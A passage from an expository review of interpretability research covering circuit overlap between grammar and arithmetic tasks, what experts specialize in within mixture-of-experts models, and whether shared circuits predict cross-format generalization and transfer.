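|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Formal circuits share only slightly more edges with one another than with functional circuits, so there is no single language network like the one in the brain. The division is clearer in faithfulness, the share of the model's performance on a task that a circuit reproduces. An algorithm that grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them put all the formal tasks together, and the separation became clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or from single coordinates of a component's output. Even so, a formal circuit typically reproduces only about a tenth of the model's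 performance on another formal task (median 0.11).

Every circuit contained every MLP block, a pattern Hanna and colleagues call an MLP backbone. Almost all the edges shared by every circuit connected MLPs, and they spanned the model's full depth, so the backbone isn't just an early stage that reads the input. Removing these shared edges cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. The backbone could do general processing that all the tasks need, but it could also partly reflect the extraction method, EAP-IG, which tends to favor MLP blocks.

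Including attention heads therefore didn't reveal a large group of heads common to all the tasks. But the circuits for three functional tasks shared more, with an average overlap of 0.27. These tasks were the Matthew-and-Robert task, naming the colors of objects, and tracking which object is in which box. All three require the model to keep track of a described situation, which suggests that they share a mechanism more specific than general reasoning.

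### Arithmetic in digits and words

Grammar and arithmetic tasks usually differ in vocabulary as well as in the type of problem. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tried to separate these two differences. They wrote the same calculations in digits ("2 * 12 + 3") and in words ("two times twelve plus three"). In other tasks, the model only had to convert between these two forms, without calculating.

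They studied five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters and took the top 2.5% of edges, between attention heads as well as MLPs, as each task's circuit. The table gives the faithfulness of some of these circuits in Qwen3-8B:

| Circuit taken from | Calculating in digits | Calculating in words | Spelling out an expression | Subject-verb agreement | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
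| Calculating in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Calculating in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out an expression | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The two calculation circuits are nearly interchangeable, although the answers are numerals such as "27" in one task and words such as "twenty-seven" in the other, so their similarity can't come only from promoting the same words. This makes it less likely that answer vocabulary explains all the separation Han and colleagues found, at least for arithmetic.

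Calculation circuits are almost useless for the two language tasks, but the circuits for agreement and categories reproduce 0.23 to 0.29 of the model's performance on calculation. Calculation's own circuits reproduce only about 0.6. In this model, the category circuit even does better on calculation than on agreement, which is supposed to be in the same domain as categories. This may be because some edges are useful for almost any task.

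The circuit for spelling out an expression scores surprisingly high on calculation, at 0.48. Fixing every circuit at 2.5% of the edges may include connections that an easy task doesn't need. When Kisako and colleagues instead used the smallest circuit that was at least 85% faithful to its own task, the spelling circuits did worse on other tasks, and arithmetic and language separated more clearly.

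They also tested a case where sharing seemed especially likely. Sentences and arithmetic expressions both have nested structure, and some experiments with people suggest that processing one structure can affect processing of the other. In one task, the model had to identify which part of an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In another, it had to find the main word of the innermost phrase in sentences such as "many students study". On sentences, the expression circuit scored 0.14, compared with 0.69 for the sentence circuit. On expressions, the sentence circuit scored 0.18, compared with 0.57 for the expression circuit.

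The circuit for finding the part to calculate first also did poorly at calculation, scoring 0.24. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may not work out the structure of an expression before calculating, and may combine several numbers at once using many narrow rules. If so, the circuits may share little because models do arithmetic differently from people. The researchers also caution that low overlap doesn't establish that circuits are independent, since a few shared edges can have large effects on several tasks.

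### Interference as a reason for separation

The brain may have specialized regions because they save energy. It uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and activating only a few neurons for each task reduces that use. Ordinary language model training doesn't penalize a model for using more neurons. Han and colleagues therefore argue that saving energy can't be necessary for specialization, and propose that separation prevents interference.

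To predict the end of a detective story, a model may need to reason about the suspects' motives, the path of a bullet and the logic of the alibis while keeping track of the grammar. If the same neurons represented all of this, the signals could interfere with each other. Interference could also arise during training, when an update that improves the model's logic changes neurons that it needs for understanding motives. Separate neurons would protect against both problems.

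This explanation is plausible, but Han and colleagues didn't test it. A single group of neurons can also keep signals apart by representing features as different directions. Specialization could also arise without conflict, because predicting a sum and predicting an emotion depend on different information. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their resemblance to the brain is weaker evidence of a general principle than a resemblance between two systems that developed independently.

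The fine-tuning experiments described earlier provide the strongest support for the training half of the explanation. In those experiments, a model's performance on an untrained task fell further when that task shared more components with the trained task. A more direct test would be to train several models from scratch on tasks that conflict to different degrees. If interference causes separation, the models whose tasks conflict most should develop the most separate neurons. This separation would reduce how much training on one task harms another, but it would also leave fewer shared neurons through which training on one could help the other.

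## What experts specialize in within mixture-of-experts models

Ordinary language models develop partly separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning, though nothing in their design requires it. A mixture-of-experts model has a division built in. Its mixture-of-experts layers replace the single MLP with several parallel networks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. If each expert handled one subject, you could learn how a model divides its work by watching which experts it uses. Researchers have tried this and disagree about what experts specialize in.

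### How a router chooses experts

Let $x$ be a token's vector when it reaches the layer. A router, usually a single matrix $W_r$, gives each of the $E$ experts a score. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\exp\big((W_r x)_i\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} \exp\big((W_r x)_j\big)}$$

The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the largest weights. If $\mathcal{T}$ is this set and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the layer adds the following to the residual stream:

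$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts, scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1, and runs the top two. A softmax over all four scores gives weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the layer adds 0.64 times the top expert's output to 0.24 times the runner-up's. Some models apply the softmax only to the chosen experts' scores, which would make the weights 0.73 and 0.27.

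The router selects experts separately for each token in every layer, so even a short sentence can involve hundreds of experts. The attention heads aren't divided into experts, and every token passes through all of them.

The number of possible choices is large:

| Model | Experts per layer | Experts run per token | Possible combinations per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 35,960 |
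| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64, plus 2 that always run | 6 | 75 million |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 4.4 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 1.4 trillion |

A combination of experts can therefore carry information that no single expert does. For example, if one expert runs for French or chemistry and another runs for French or law, the two running together indicate French, though neither does alone. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) suggests that these combinations, or the paths tokens take through successive layers, may be easier to interpret than individual experts. Most research so far has looked at one expert at a time.

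### Load balancing and shared experts

Without some intervention, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others get too little training to be useful. Developers usually prevent this with load balancing, which adds a training penalty for uneven use of the experts. An expert has to receive tokens to specialize, but balanced use doesn't guarantee specialization, because a router could also satisfy the penalty by distributing tokens at random.

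Lasy and colleagues argue that load balancing can work against specialization by subject. Training processes text in batches, and a small batch may cover only a few subjects. If the load-balancing penalty requires even use of the experts within each batch, tokens on the same subject have to go to many experts. This argument is weaker for OLMoE-1B-7B, whose batches of 4 million tokens should cover many subjects, unless its developers applied the penalty to smaller portions of each batch.

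Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router chooses. DeepSeek's developers introduced them to handle knowledge that every text needs, hoping to free the remaining experts, called routed experts, to specialize. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, question whether this works, because they find that the model also uses some routed experts for every subject.

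### Languages, topics or tokens

Early studies gave conflicting answers about what experts specialize in. Beginning in 2020, some research on multilingual models reported experts that mainly handled particular languages. Mixtral, a model from December 2023, runs two of eight experts per layer. "Mixtral of Experts" reported little variation in routing between sources of text, such as scientific papers and code, and concluded that routing followed syntax more than topic. The OpenMoE paper also found that routing depended largely on the token itself. But the OLMoE paper reported experts that were used more often for certain domains.

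Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, a newer model from OpenAI, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. For each expert $E_i$ and source $u$, they calculated

$$\frac{p(u \mid E_i)}{p(u)}$$

which compares the source's share of the expert's tokens with its share of all the text. A value of 1 means that the expert has no preference for or against that source. If each source had its own experts, most values would be near 0 and a few would be very high. Instead, most were close to 1, although a few experts strongly preferred code or scientific papers.

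This makes it unlikely that experts divide neatly by source. They could still specialize in something narrower than a source, or in something that occurs in many sources, such as a grammatical construction.

### A standing committee

Wang and colleagues propose that each layer has a "standing committee" of experts that the model relies on in every domain. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains and averaged each expert's routing weight over the questions in each domain. They compared the top $k$ experts across domains, where $k$ is the number of experts the model runs per token.

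The average Jaccard index was about 0.87 in all three models studied: OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that value, two sets of eight experts share about 7.4 experts. Two random sets of eight from 64 would share one on average.

To qualify for the committee, an expert must be in the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains and have one of the best combinations of high average rank and stable rank. This leaves one to five experts per layer. In Wang and colleagues' own results, the committee receives more than half of the routing weight in only 15 of 90 layers, none of them in OLMoE, although they claim that it consistently receives most of the weight.

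The highest combined share of routing weight is 70.5%, for four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. That model uses six routed experts per token, so four of them would receive 67% even if all six had equal weights. The main finding is therefore that the router tends to choose the same experts in every domain. There is much less evidence that a few of these experts receive far more weight than the others.

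The prompts might explain part of this finding. The researchers usually measured routing at the last token of the prompt. If every exam question ends with the same words, such as a request for the answer, the router receives a similar vector whatever the subject.

They also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and found committees of one to four experts. In the 14 layers with results on both kinds of text, only 8 of the 28 committee members for web text were also on the exam committee for the same layer. That is more than the one or so expected by chance, but it suggests that membership depends heavily on the kind of text. When the researchers made OLMoE run six experts per token instead of eight, only 39% of the original committee remained.

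Wang and colleagues suggest that the committee handles reasoning and syntax while other experts supply specialized knowledge. Their evidence is that tokens such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" go to the same committee experts in several domains. This shows that the router routes common words similarly across subjects, but not that these experts control the model's reasoning.

They also ran an ablation, since a router can choose an expert often without the model needing it. They prevented DeepSeek-V2-Lite from using the committee in one layer at a time:

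| Layer without its committee | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

Guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy, so the model seems to have lost its ability to respond properly as well as its knowledge. The drop to 9% is striking because the committee for layer 10 has only one expert. That expert might do something that almost any output requires, such as keeping activations at a normal size.

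Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this ablation with removing random experts or other experts the router chooses equally often. The ablation therefore shows that the committee matters, but not that it matters more than other frequently used experts.

### Experts that perform small operations

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialize in narrow tasks. To find out what an expert does, they looked for passages in which it makes the largest contribution to the residual stream, as measured by

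$$g_i(x)\, \lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2$$

The routing weight alone isn't enough, because an expert can run and still add almost nothing. They gave a language model the top 20 passages, along with the words that the expert promoted most at those points, and asked it to describe the expert's job in one sentence. Some of the experts they describe are very specific:

| Model | Layer | Apparent job |
|---|---|---|
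| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1 | Continuing words with chemical or biological endings, such as "-amine" |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 14 | Completing the names of rules in role-playing games |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 15 | Closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting technical documents |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 15 | Continuing phrases after words such as "and" and "or" |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44 | Continuing descriptions of Iranian provinces, counties and districts |

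This account could explain why earlier studies disagreed. An expert that closes brackets in LaTeX would look like a mathematics expert to researchers who study topics and a punctuation expert to researchers who study tokens.

To test the descriptions, the researchers asked another language model to use them to distinguish ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which it wasn't. They reported the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of passages marked active that really were) and recall $R$ (the share of active passages that the model found):

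$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Most experts scored above 0.8. But the active passages were those where the expert made an especially large contribution, so a description could fit them well and still miss most of what the expert does.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the experts influence the output as described. They picked 30 experts in OLMoE and generated new sentences from each one's description. One expert, for instance, should respond to "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room" by promoting "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the logit of the target word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert.

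The router consistently chose the expert on sentences that matched its description, so the descriptions help predict routing. It left the expert out on 80% of sentences written for other experts, compared with 87.5% expected from random choice, so this second result doesn't show selectivity. An ablation would be needed to show that the model relies on that expert to predict "room".

The same work reports that neurons inside experts are easier to interpret than neurons in dense models, which run one MLP for every token. In a comparison of 12 models, the researchers tried to detect each of 58 concepts from a single neuron's activation, and the mixture-of-experts models generally did better. The advantage was larger in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts, and OLMoE also did better than a dense model with a similar total number of parameters. But the researchers kept the best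 result from any layer or expert. This gives a model with many experts per layer more chances of a high score, so the real advantage may be smaller.

Finally, they grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related words and measured how much each expert's output differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was greatest with 5,000 clusters, which they take as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because merging clusters hides differences between their words and so tends to lower the measure anyway.

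### Bundles of unrelated topics

Lasy and colleagues argue that a typical expert has many narrow specialties with little in common. They call this superposed specialization, by analogy with the way networks represent more features than they have dimensions. One expert in their study is active for C/C++ preprocessor directives as well as herbs and spices, and another for medical conditions as well as electronic components.

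They offer two explanations. The first is load balancing, for the reason given above. The second is that topics that rarely occur together interfere less when they share an expert. A text about spices seldom contains C code, so the same neurons can process both with little risk of confusion.

To identify an expert's specialties, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features. They then estimated how much each feature contributes to the router's choice. Let $h_i$ be the score for expert $i$, and $\tau_i$ the score it must beat to be among the top $k$. The margin is $m_i = h_i - \tau_i$, and the contribution of feature $f$ is approximately

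$$c_{if} = z_f\, d_f^{\top} \nabla_x m_i(x)$$

where $z_f$ is how active the feature is and $d_f$ is its direction. This is the same straight-line estimate as in attribution patching, applied to the router instead of the answer.

For each expert, the researchers took the 20 features that most distinctively favored it and sorted short descriptions of them into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had one coherent specialty, its 20 features should fall into one group. On average, they fell into 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, while random features would fall into about 16.6. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than random ones, but far from sharing a single topic.

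The method probably makes experts look somewhat more scattered than they are. With 50 groups, a broad subject such as medicine could be split among several, so even a medical expert might not score 1. The researchers also assigned each feature to only one expert, which could separate related features. But these choices can't easily explain why C code and spices end up in the same expert.

### Why the same descriptions score differently

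Lasy and colleagues also tested how well the expert descriptions of Herbst and colleagues predict routing, and got much lower scores:

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions based on many features | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Descriptions based on an expert's largest contributions | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the tokens an expert processes most often | 0.30 | 0.34 |

These are F1 scores, and they aren't directly comparable with the earlier scores above 0.8. Half of the passages in the earlier test were positive examples, so a model that always answered "active" would have scored 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. In the new test only 15% were positive, and the same strategy would score 0.26. The new test also used more ordinary passages and had a stricter standard for matches.

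Even so, in OLMoE the descriptions based on large contributions did slightly worse than a simple list of tokens. For 19% of its experts, the descriptions were too narrow to predict anything correctly. The most likely explanation is that they describe when an expert contributes most, while the router also chooses it for many other tokens.

The feature-based descriptions are also incomplete. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, their precision was 0.47 and their recall was 0.64. More than half of the predictions that an expert would be active on a passage were wrong, and about a third of the passages in which the expert was active were missed.

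These tests examine why the router chooses an expert and provide little evidence about what the expert then does. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether tokens go to the same expert because their content is similar or because they need similar processing. An expert that receives tokens about both spices and C code might apply the same operation to each, or it might use different neurons for each, in which case the two topics would share an expert but not a mechanism.

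### Neuron groups that cross expert boundaries

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at the neurons inside experts. They studied six models and nine kinds of text. Eight of these were free-form and multiple-choice versions of chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese text, and the other was code. They scored neuron $n$ in expert $i$ by the size of its contribution to the residual stream over all tokens $t$:

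$$I_{i,n} = \sqrt{\sum_t \big(g_i(t)\, a_{i,n}(t)\big)^2}\ \cdot \lVert w_{i,n} \rVert_2$$

Here $a_{i,n}(t)$ is the neuron's activation and $w_{i,n}$ is the vector it writes. The routing weight $g_i(t)$ is zero when the expert doesn't run.

The researchers selected the highest-scoring 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, depending on the model, while different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Chance would give about 6%. A neuron can score highly just because the router often uses its expert, so the researchers also divided each neuron's score by the number of tokens its expert processed. After this correction, the gap between same-kind and different-kind overlap was still 27 to 40 percentage points.

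These neurons were spread unevenly across many experts. Among the neurons selected for only one kind of text, Zhou and colleagues identified the experts that had an unusually large share. For a given kind of text, these experts made up 13% to 23% of all experts but contained 66% to 83% of such neurons.

On new text, the router also selected these experts more often for the matching kind. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they received 40% of routing choices on matching text and 14% on other text. The gap was much smaller in Qwen1.5-MoE, at 27% and 23%. An expert can therefore contain neurons for several domains while the router still selects it more often for one of them.

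Format mattered as well as subject. Free-form and multiple-choice texts on the same subject shared only about 35% of their selected neurons on average.

Expert-level measures can also miss changes during training. Between consecutive checkpoints of OLMoE's pretraining, the ranking of experts by importance had a typical correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.94 for neurons. The small changes in neuron rankings accumulated, and the correlation between the first and last checkpoints was only 0.34.

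### Removing neurons and experts

To see whether models need these neurons, Zhou and colleagues set the top 10% for one kind of text to zero and tested the model on matching tasks. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons that were least important overall. The results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B include:

| Test | Neurons removed | Intact model | Least important neurons removed | Matching neurons removed |
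|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | Code | 98.2% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Grade-school math | Free-form mathematics | 97.1% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
| Chinese multiple-choice exam | Free-form Chinese | 84.4% | 83.7% | 76.8% |
| Chinese multiple-choice exam | Multiple-choice Chinese | 84.4% | 83.7% | 37.4% |

The model needs the selected neurons for these tasks. The reported scores cover only tasks that match the removed neurons, so they don't show whether the model could still do mathematics without its code neurons. Some neurons are important for several kinds of text, and removing those could damage almost any ability.

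The two rows for the Chinese exam provide some evidence of specificity. Both sets of neurons came from Chinese text and were the same size, but removing the multiple-choice set did far more damage. The difference seems to reflect format more than language or subject. Not every model showed this difference, however. Removing either set from Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its score to between 26% and 30%, close to guessing.

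Further evidence comes from pruning, which permanently removes parts of a model to make it smaller. Zhou and colleagues removed half of the neurons in the routed experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The pruned model solved 0.6% of the problems in a coding test when they used eleven kinds of text to choose which neurons to keep, and 63.4% when they used only the five that involve free-form writing. Which abilities survive therefore depends a lot on which neurons remain.

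However, removing whole experts can work better than removing neurons. A method that removed half of this model's experts preserved 77% of the model's average performance, compared with 61% for the better of the two neuron-based methods that used all eleven kinds of text.

Lasy and colleagues cite other studies in which removing half of a model's experts left its ability to write code largely intact, and disabling a few experts could turn a model's refusals of unsafe requests on or off. They point out that such results show an expert takes part in a task, not that it does only that task.

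### Which accounts conflict

The standing committee is hard to reconcile with the neuron groups, because both studies include OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Wang and colleagues find nearly the same top experts in every domain, while Zhou and colleagues find clear routing preferences between domains. The different texts probably explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues used exam questions, which are in English and multiple-choice whether they cover law or physics, and usually looked only at the last token. Zhou and colleagues included every token, and their texts differed more in language and format. Repeating the committee analysis on every token of Zhou and colleagues' texts would show how much of the disagreement remains.

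Herbst and colleagues disagree with Lasy and colleagues about how many functions an expert has. Their measurements could both be right if an expert contributes most to one narrow task but also runs for many unrelated topics. Their conclusions would still conflict, because a single description would cover only part of what the expert does. Researchers could test this by removing the LaTeX expert and checking the model's predictions on other topics that often activate it. If those predictions got much worse, closing brackets couldn't be the expert's only important function.

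The other accounts mostly describe different levels. An expert could handle both spices and C code using separate neurons for each. Zhou and colleagues found something similar for broad domains, but they didn't test topics this narrow.

### Designs that impose a division

If experts mix topics because there are too few of them, adding more should reduce the mixing. Lasy and colleagues cite research that found individual experts easier to interpret in models with far more experts than usual. However, these models are less efficient. One of the designs needs more experts than would give the best performance for a fixed amount of computation, and more than strong open models typically have.

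Developers can also decide what the modules should do. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025) proposes a model with modules based on brain networks for functions such as language, logic and social reasoning. Since training assigns these roles in advance, a clear separation between the modules would show that a model can work this way, but it would not be evidence that models divide their work like this without assigned roles.

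### What comes from the architecture

Several features of experts would exist regardless of what the model had learned. Most experts are inactive for any given token because the layer runs only $k$ of them. These $k$ experts receive all the weight that affects the output, so a high concentration of weight at one token position isn't evidence of what the model learned. If there are more topics than experts, some experts have to handle more than one topic.

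Training determines which tokens go to the same expert and which neurons respond inside it. The evidence for specialization is strongest for neurons, because the same ones respond to new samples of the same kind of text, and removing them severely harms performance on tasks that use such text. But dense models also develop neurons for particular domains, so this specialization doesn't require experts. The boundaries between experts seem to influence where these neurons end up, but not to determine how the model divides its work.

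Two tasks that use the same experts may still rely on different neurons, just as two tasks in a dense model can use the same MLP block in different ways. Even tasks with no experts in common share every attention head and the residual stream, so they aren't fully separate.

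## Whether circuit overlap predicts which skills carry over

If shared circuits explain why skills carry over, skills should carry over more between tasks whose circuits overlap more. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) includes an early test of this with soft prompts, which are trained vectors that steer a model toward a task while its weights stay fixed. A soft prompt trained for one task sometimes works for another, and it tended to work better when the two tasks' prompts activated more of the same neurons. The average rank correlation was 0.53, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical. Counting only the 20% of neurons most important for the target task raised the correlation to 0.71.

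### Sums in digits and in words

A model that can solve "44 + 22 =" often fails on "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuit overlap predicts such failures in 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The 2,000 test problems were additions and subtractions of two or three numbers, each with two or three digits, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

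They found the circuits by attribution patching, comparing each problem with a version that swapped plus and minus. The usual method scores neurons by their support for the right answer. In a format where the model is mostly wrong, this would find neurons that could produce the right answer instead of those that produce the model's actual answer. De Varda and colleagues therefore used the model's own answers:

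$$m(z) = \log P(\hat y \mid z) - \log P(\hat y' \mid z)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's answer to the original problem, $\hat y'$ is its answer to the swapped version, and $z$ is the prompt. The circuit for a format is the 1% of MLP neurons with the highest average scores at the last token.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
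|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

All three overlaps are far above the chance level of 0.005. The English circuit shares about a quarter of its neurons with the numeric one, and the Spanish and Italian circuits share about one in seven. English has the most overlap and Italian the least in every model. But three formats are very few, and the differences in overlap don't match the differences in accuracy well. Spanish and Italian overlap with the numeric circuit almost equally, yet median accuracy is more than twice as high in Spanish.

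The correlations across models are also imprecise. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.92, and the interval for Italian runs from about −0.11 to 0.81. The Italian result could therefore reflect no relationship or one as strong as in English. Several models belong to the same family, so they aren't fully independent, and the correlations don't adjust for model size.

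### Predicting individual answers

Thousands of individual problems give a more precise test. For each one, de Varda and colleagues calculated how much the model relied on its numeric circuit $S$:

$$\text{loading}(x) = \sum_{i \in S} \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

where $x'$ is the swapped problem and $M$ is the preference $m$, rescaled to be 1 on the original problem and 0 on the swapped one.

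Problems that a model solved in words had higher loadings than those it got wrong. The correlation between loading and correctness was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English (median 0.38), 11 for Spanish (0.32) and 9 for Italian (0.29). The correlation also held when the researchers replaced the straight-line estimate with actual patching. They copied the numeric circuit's activations from the original problem into the swapped one and measured how much of the original preference returned. This amount correlated positively with correctness in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and the correlations were stronger than for random neurons.

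Accuracy was close to zero when loading was low, and although the model was more likely to be right when loading was high, it still often failed. You would expect this if the numeric circuit is one necessary stage among several, as in the two-stage example at the beginning.

However, part of the asymmetry arises because the models rarely succeed. At 6.8% accuracy, predicting that every answer is wrong would be correct 93% of the time. To show that low loading predicts failure better than high loading predicts success, researchers would need to compare the two on problems where right and wrong answers are equally common.

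Loading may be low because the model never turns the words into numbers that the circuit can use. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) gives some behavioral evidence for a problem of this kind. Writing the digits of a sum in a less common script, with the rest of the prompt in English, lowered accuracy by about 66% to 87% on average. Of the remedies tested, a key matching those digits to the standard ones helped most, which suggests that the models could add but had trouble reading the numerals.

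De Varda and colleagues also compared loading with simpler predictors in Llama-3.1-8B. Two were probes, classifiers trained on numeric problems to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would be right. The other two measured confidence, through the average log-probability of the model's answer and through answer entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Loading did as well as both probes or better in every format, without needing any labeled answers. It did less well against answer entropy:

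| Format | Variation in correctness attributed to loading | Variation attributed to answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English words | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish words | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian words | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading remained a significant predictor alongside all four alternatives, so it isn't just another measure of confidence. Answer entropy is easier to calculate, though, and could be used by anyone who only wants to flag likely mistakes. Loading is mainly useful because it connects a mistake to particular neurons. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why the prediction works or when it should fail, and they don't know what computation the shared neurons perform.

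### Circuit stability

The circuit can also vary within a single format. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposed that a model generalizes better when it uses the same circuit for every variety of a task. Instead of deciding which edges belong to the circuit, he gave every edge $e$ a score for each variety $s$:

$$c_s(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\big[L(M_{\setminus e}(x),y) - L(M(x),y)\big]$$

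An edge's score is the average change in the performance measure $L$ when the model $M$ runs without that edge. The model's stability is the average rank correlation between the edge scores for two varieties of the task. If the task can be divided into varieties in several ways, the stability is the lowest of these averages.

Sun divided addition into 64 varieties by giving each of the two numbers between one and eight digits. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits formed roughly five families. For instance, one contained sums of two equally long numbers, and two others contained sums where the first or the second number was longer. Accuracy also differed between families. Swapping the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, even though the sum is the same, and accuracy was usually higher with the longer number first. Within a family, accuracy fell smoothly as the numbers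 got longer.

Sun calls this a potential causal link, which is fair for a correlation in one model. A weakness of his measure is that it ranks all 79,000 or so edges, so the 200 most important ones barely affect it. Two varieties could use the same main edges and still get a low correlation because the thousands of unimportant edges are ranked differently. Sun checked the top 200 edges separately and found that varieties within a family had many in common.

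*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* also tests phi-1.5, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on logical expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression whose only operator is "not" can't change its value, yet the model used measurably different circuits with and without them, and its accuracy fell by 40% when they were added. Parentheses can change the value of expressions with "and" or "or". The circuits differed there too, but accuracy stayed about the same. Sun considers this difference in circuits appropriate because the order of evaluation changes. Different circuits can thus accompany failure or success, and predicting which requires knowing beforehand whether the two kinds of problem need different computations.

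Different circuits can also perform the same task, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying and for subject-verb agreement. Sun accepts that his measure would count such duplicates as instability. He defends this by arguing that a model with redundant mechanisms is more complex, and that learning theory gives weaker guarantees for more complex models. That argument is about models in general, so it doesn't show that a particular duplicate will fail.

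### Learning longer problems from a related task

In the studies described so far, no model learned anything between the two tests, so the results concern format generalization and similar abilities, not transfer. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, with six layers of six heads each, on short examples of a main task together with longer examples of related tasks. They then tested the models on the main task at the longer lengths.

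| Main task | Longest training example | Related task or tasks | Longest training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 16 digits | Adding without carrying, and marking where carries occur | 32 digits |
| Adding two numbers | 16 digits | Subtracting | 32 digits |
| Adding two numbers | 8 digits | Multiplying by a three-digit number, with written steps | 16 digits |
| Copying a string | 16 characters | Finding which character followed a given substring | 32 characters |
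| Reversing a string and switching upper and lower case | 16 characters | Reversing, and switching case, as separate tasks | 32 characters |
| Tracing a search through a maze, including dead ends | 32 squares | Finding the shortest path | 64 squares |

In the arithmetic tasks, all numbers were written backwards, which makes the tasks easier to learn. Models trained only on a main task failed on inputs slightly longer than the longest they had trained on. When models also trained on the related tasks, the best runs often handled the main task at nearly the full length of those related tasks, despite never having seen it at that length. Each of the two maze tasks helped the other.

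As controls, Cai and colleagues paired addition with a task that had the same format but only required copying the first number, and paired copying a string with reversing one. Neither pairing extended the main task to longer inputs, so seeing longer inputs in the other task wasn't enough. Training on two related tasks helped more than training on only one of them, and addition without carrying helped more than marking the carries.

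This is good evidence of transfer, but it was unreliable. Five runs that differed only in their initial weights gave noticeably different results, and accuracy on additions of 17 to 32 digits rose and fell during training. Cai and colleagues used this variation to look for a link with shared attention heads. At successive checkpoints, they compared the two tasks in two ways:

$$D_{\text{attention}} = \sum_h \sum_{i,j} \big|A^{(1)}_{h,ij} - A^{(2)}_{h,ij}\big|, \qquad D_{\text{ablation}} = \frac{1}{36}\sum_h \big|\Delta^{(1)}_h - \Delta^{(2)}_h\big|$$

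The first measures how differently each head $h$ attends in the two tasks. The second measures how differently the tasks depend on each head, using $\Delta_h$, the drop in accuracy when the head's average output replaces its actual output.

For related arithmetic tasks, both differences shrank as the main task caught up with the longer one. For string tasks, only the ablation measure tracked transfer. Neither measure tracked it for addition and its copying control.

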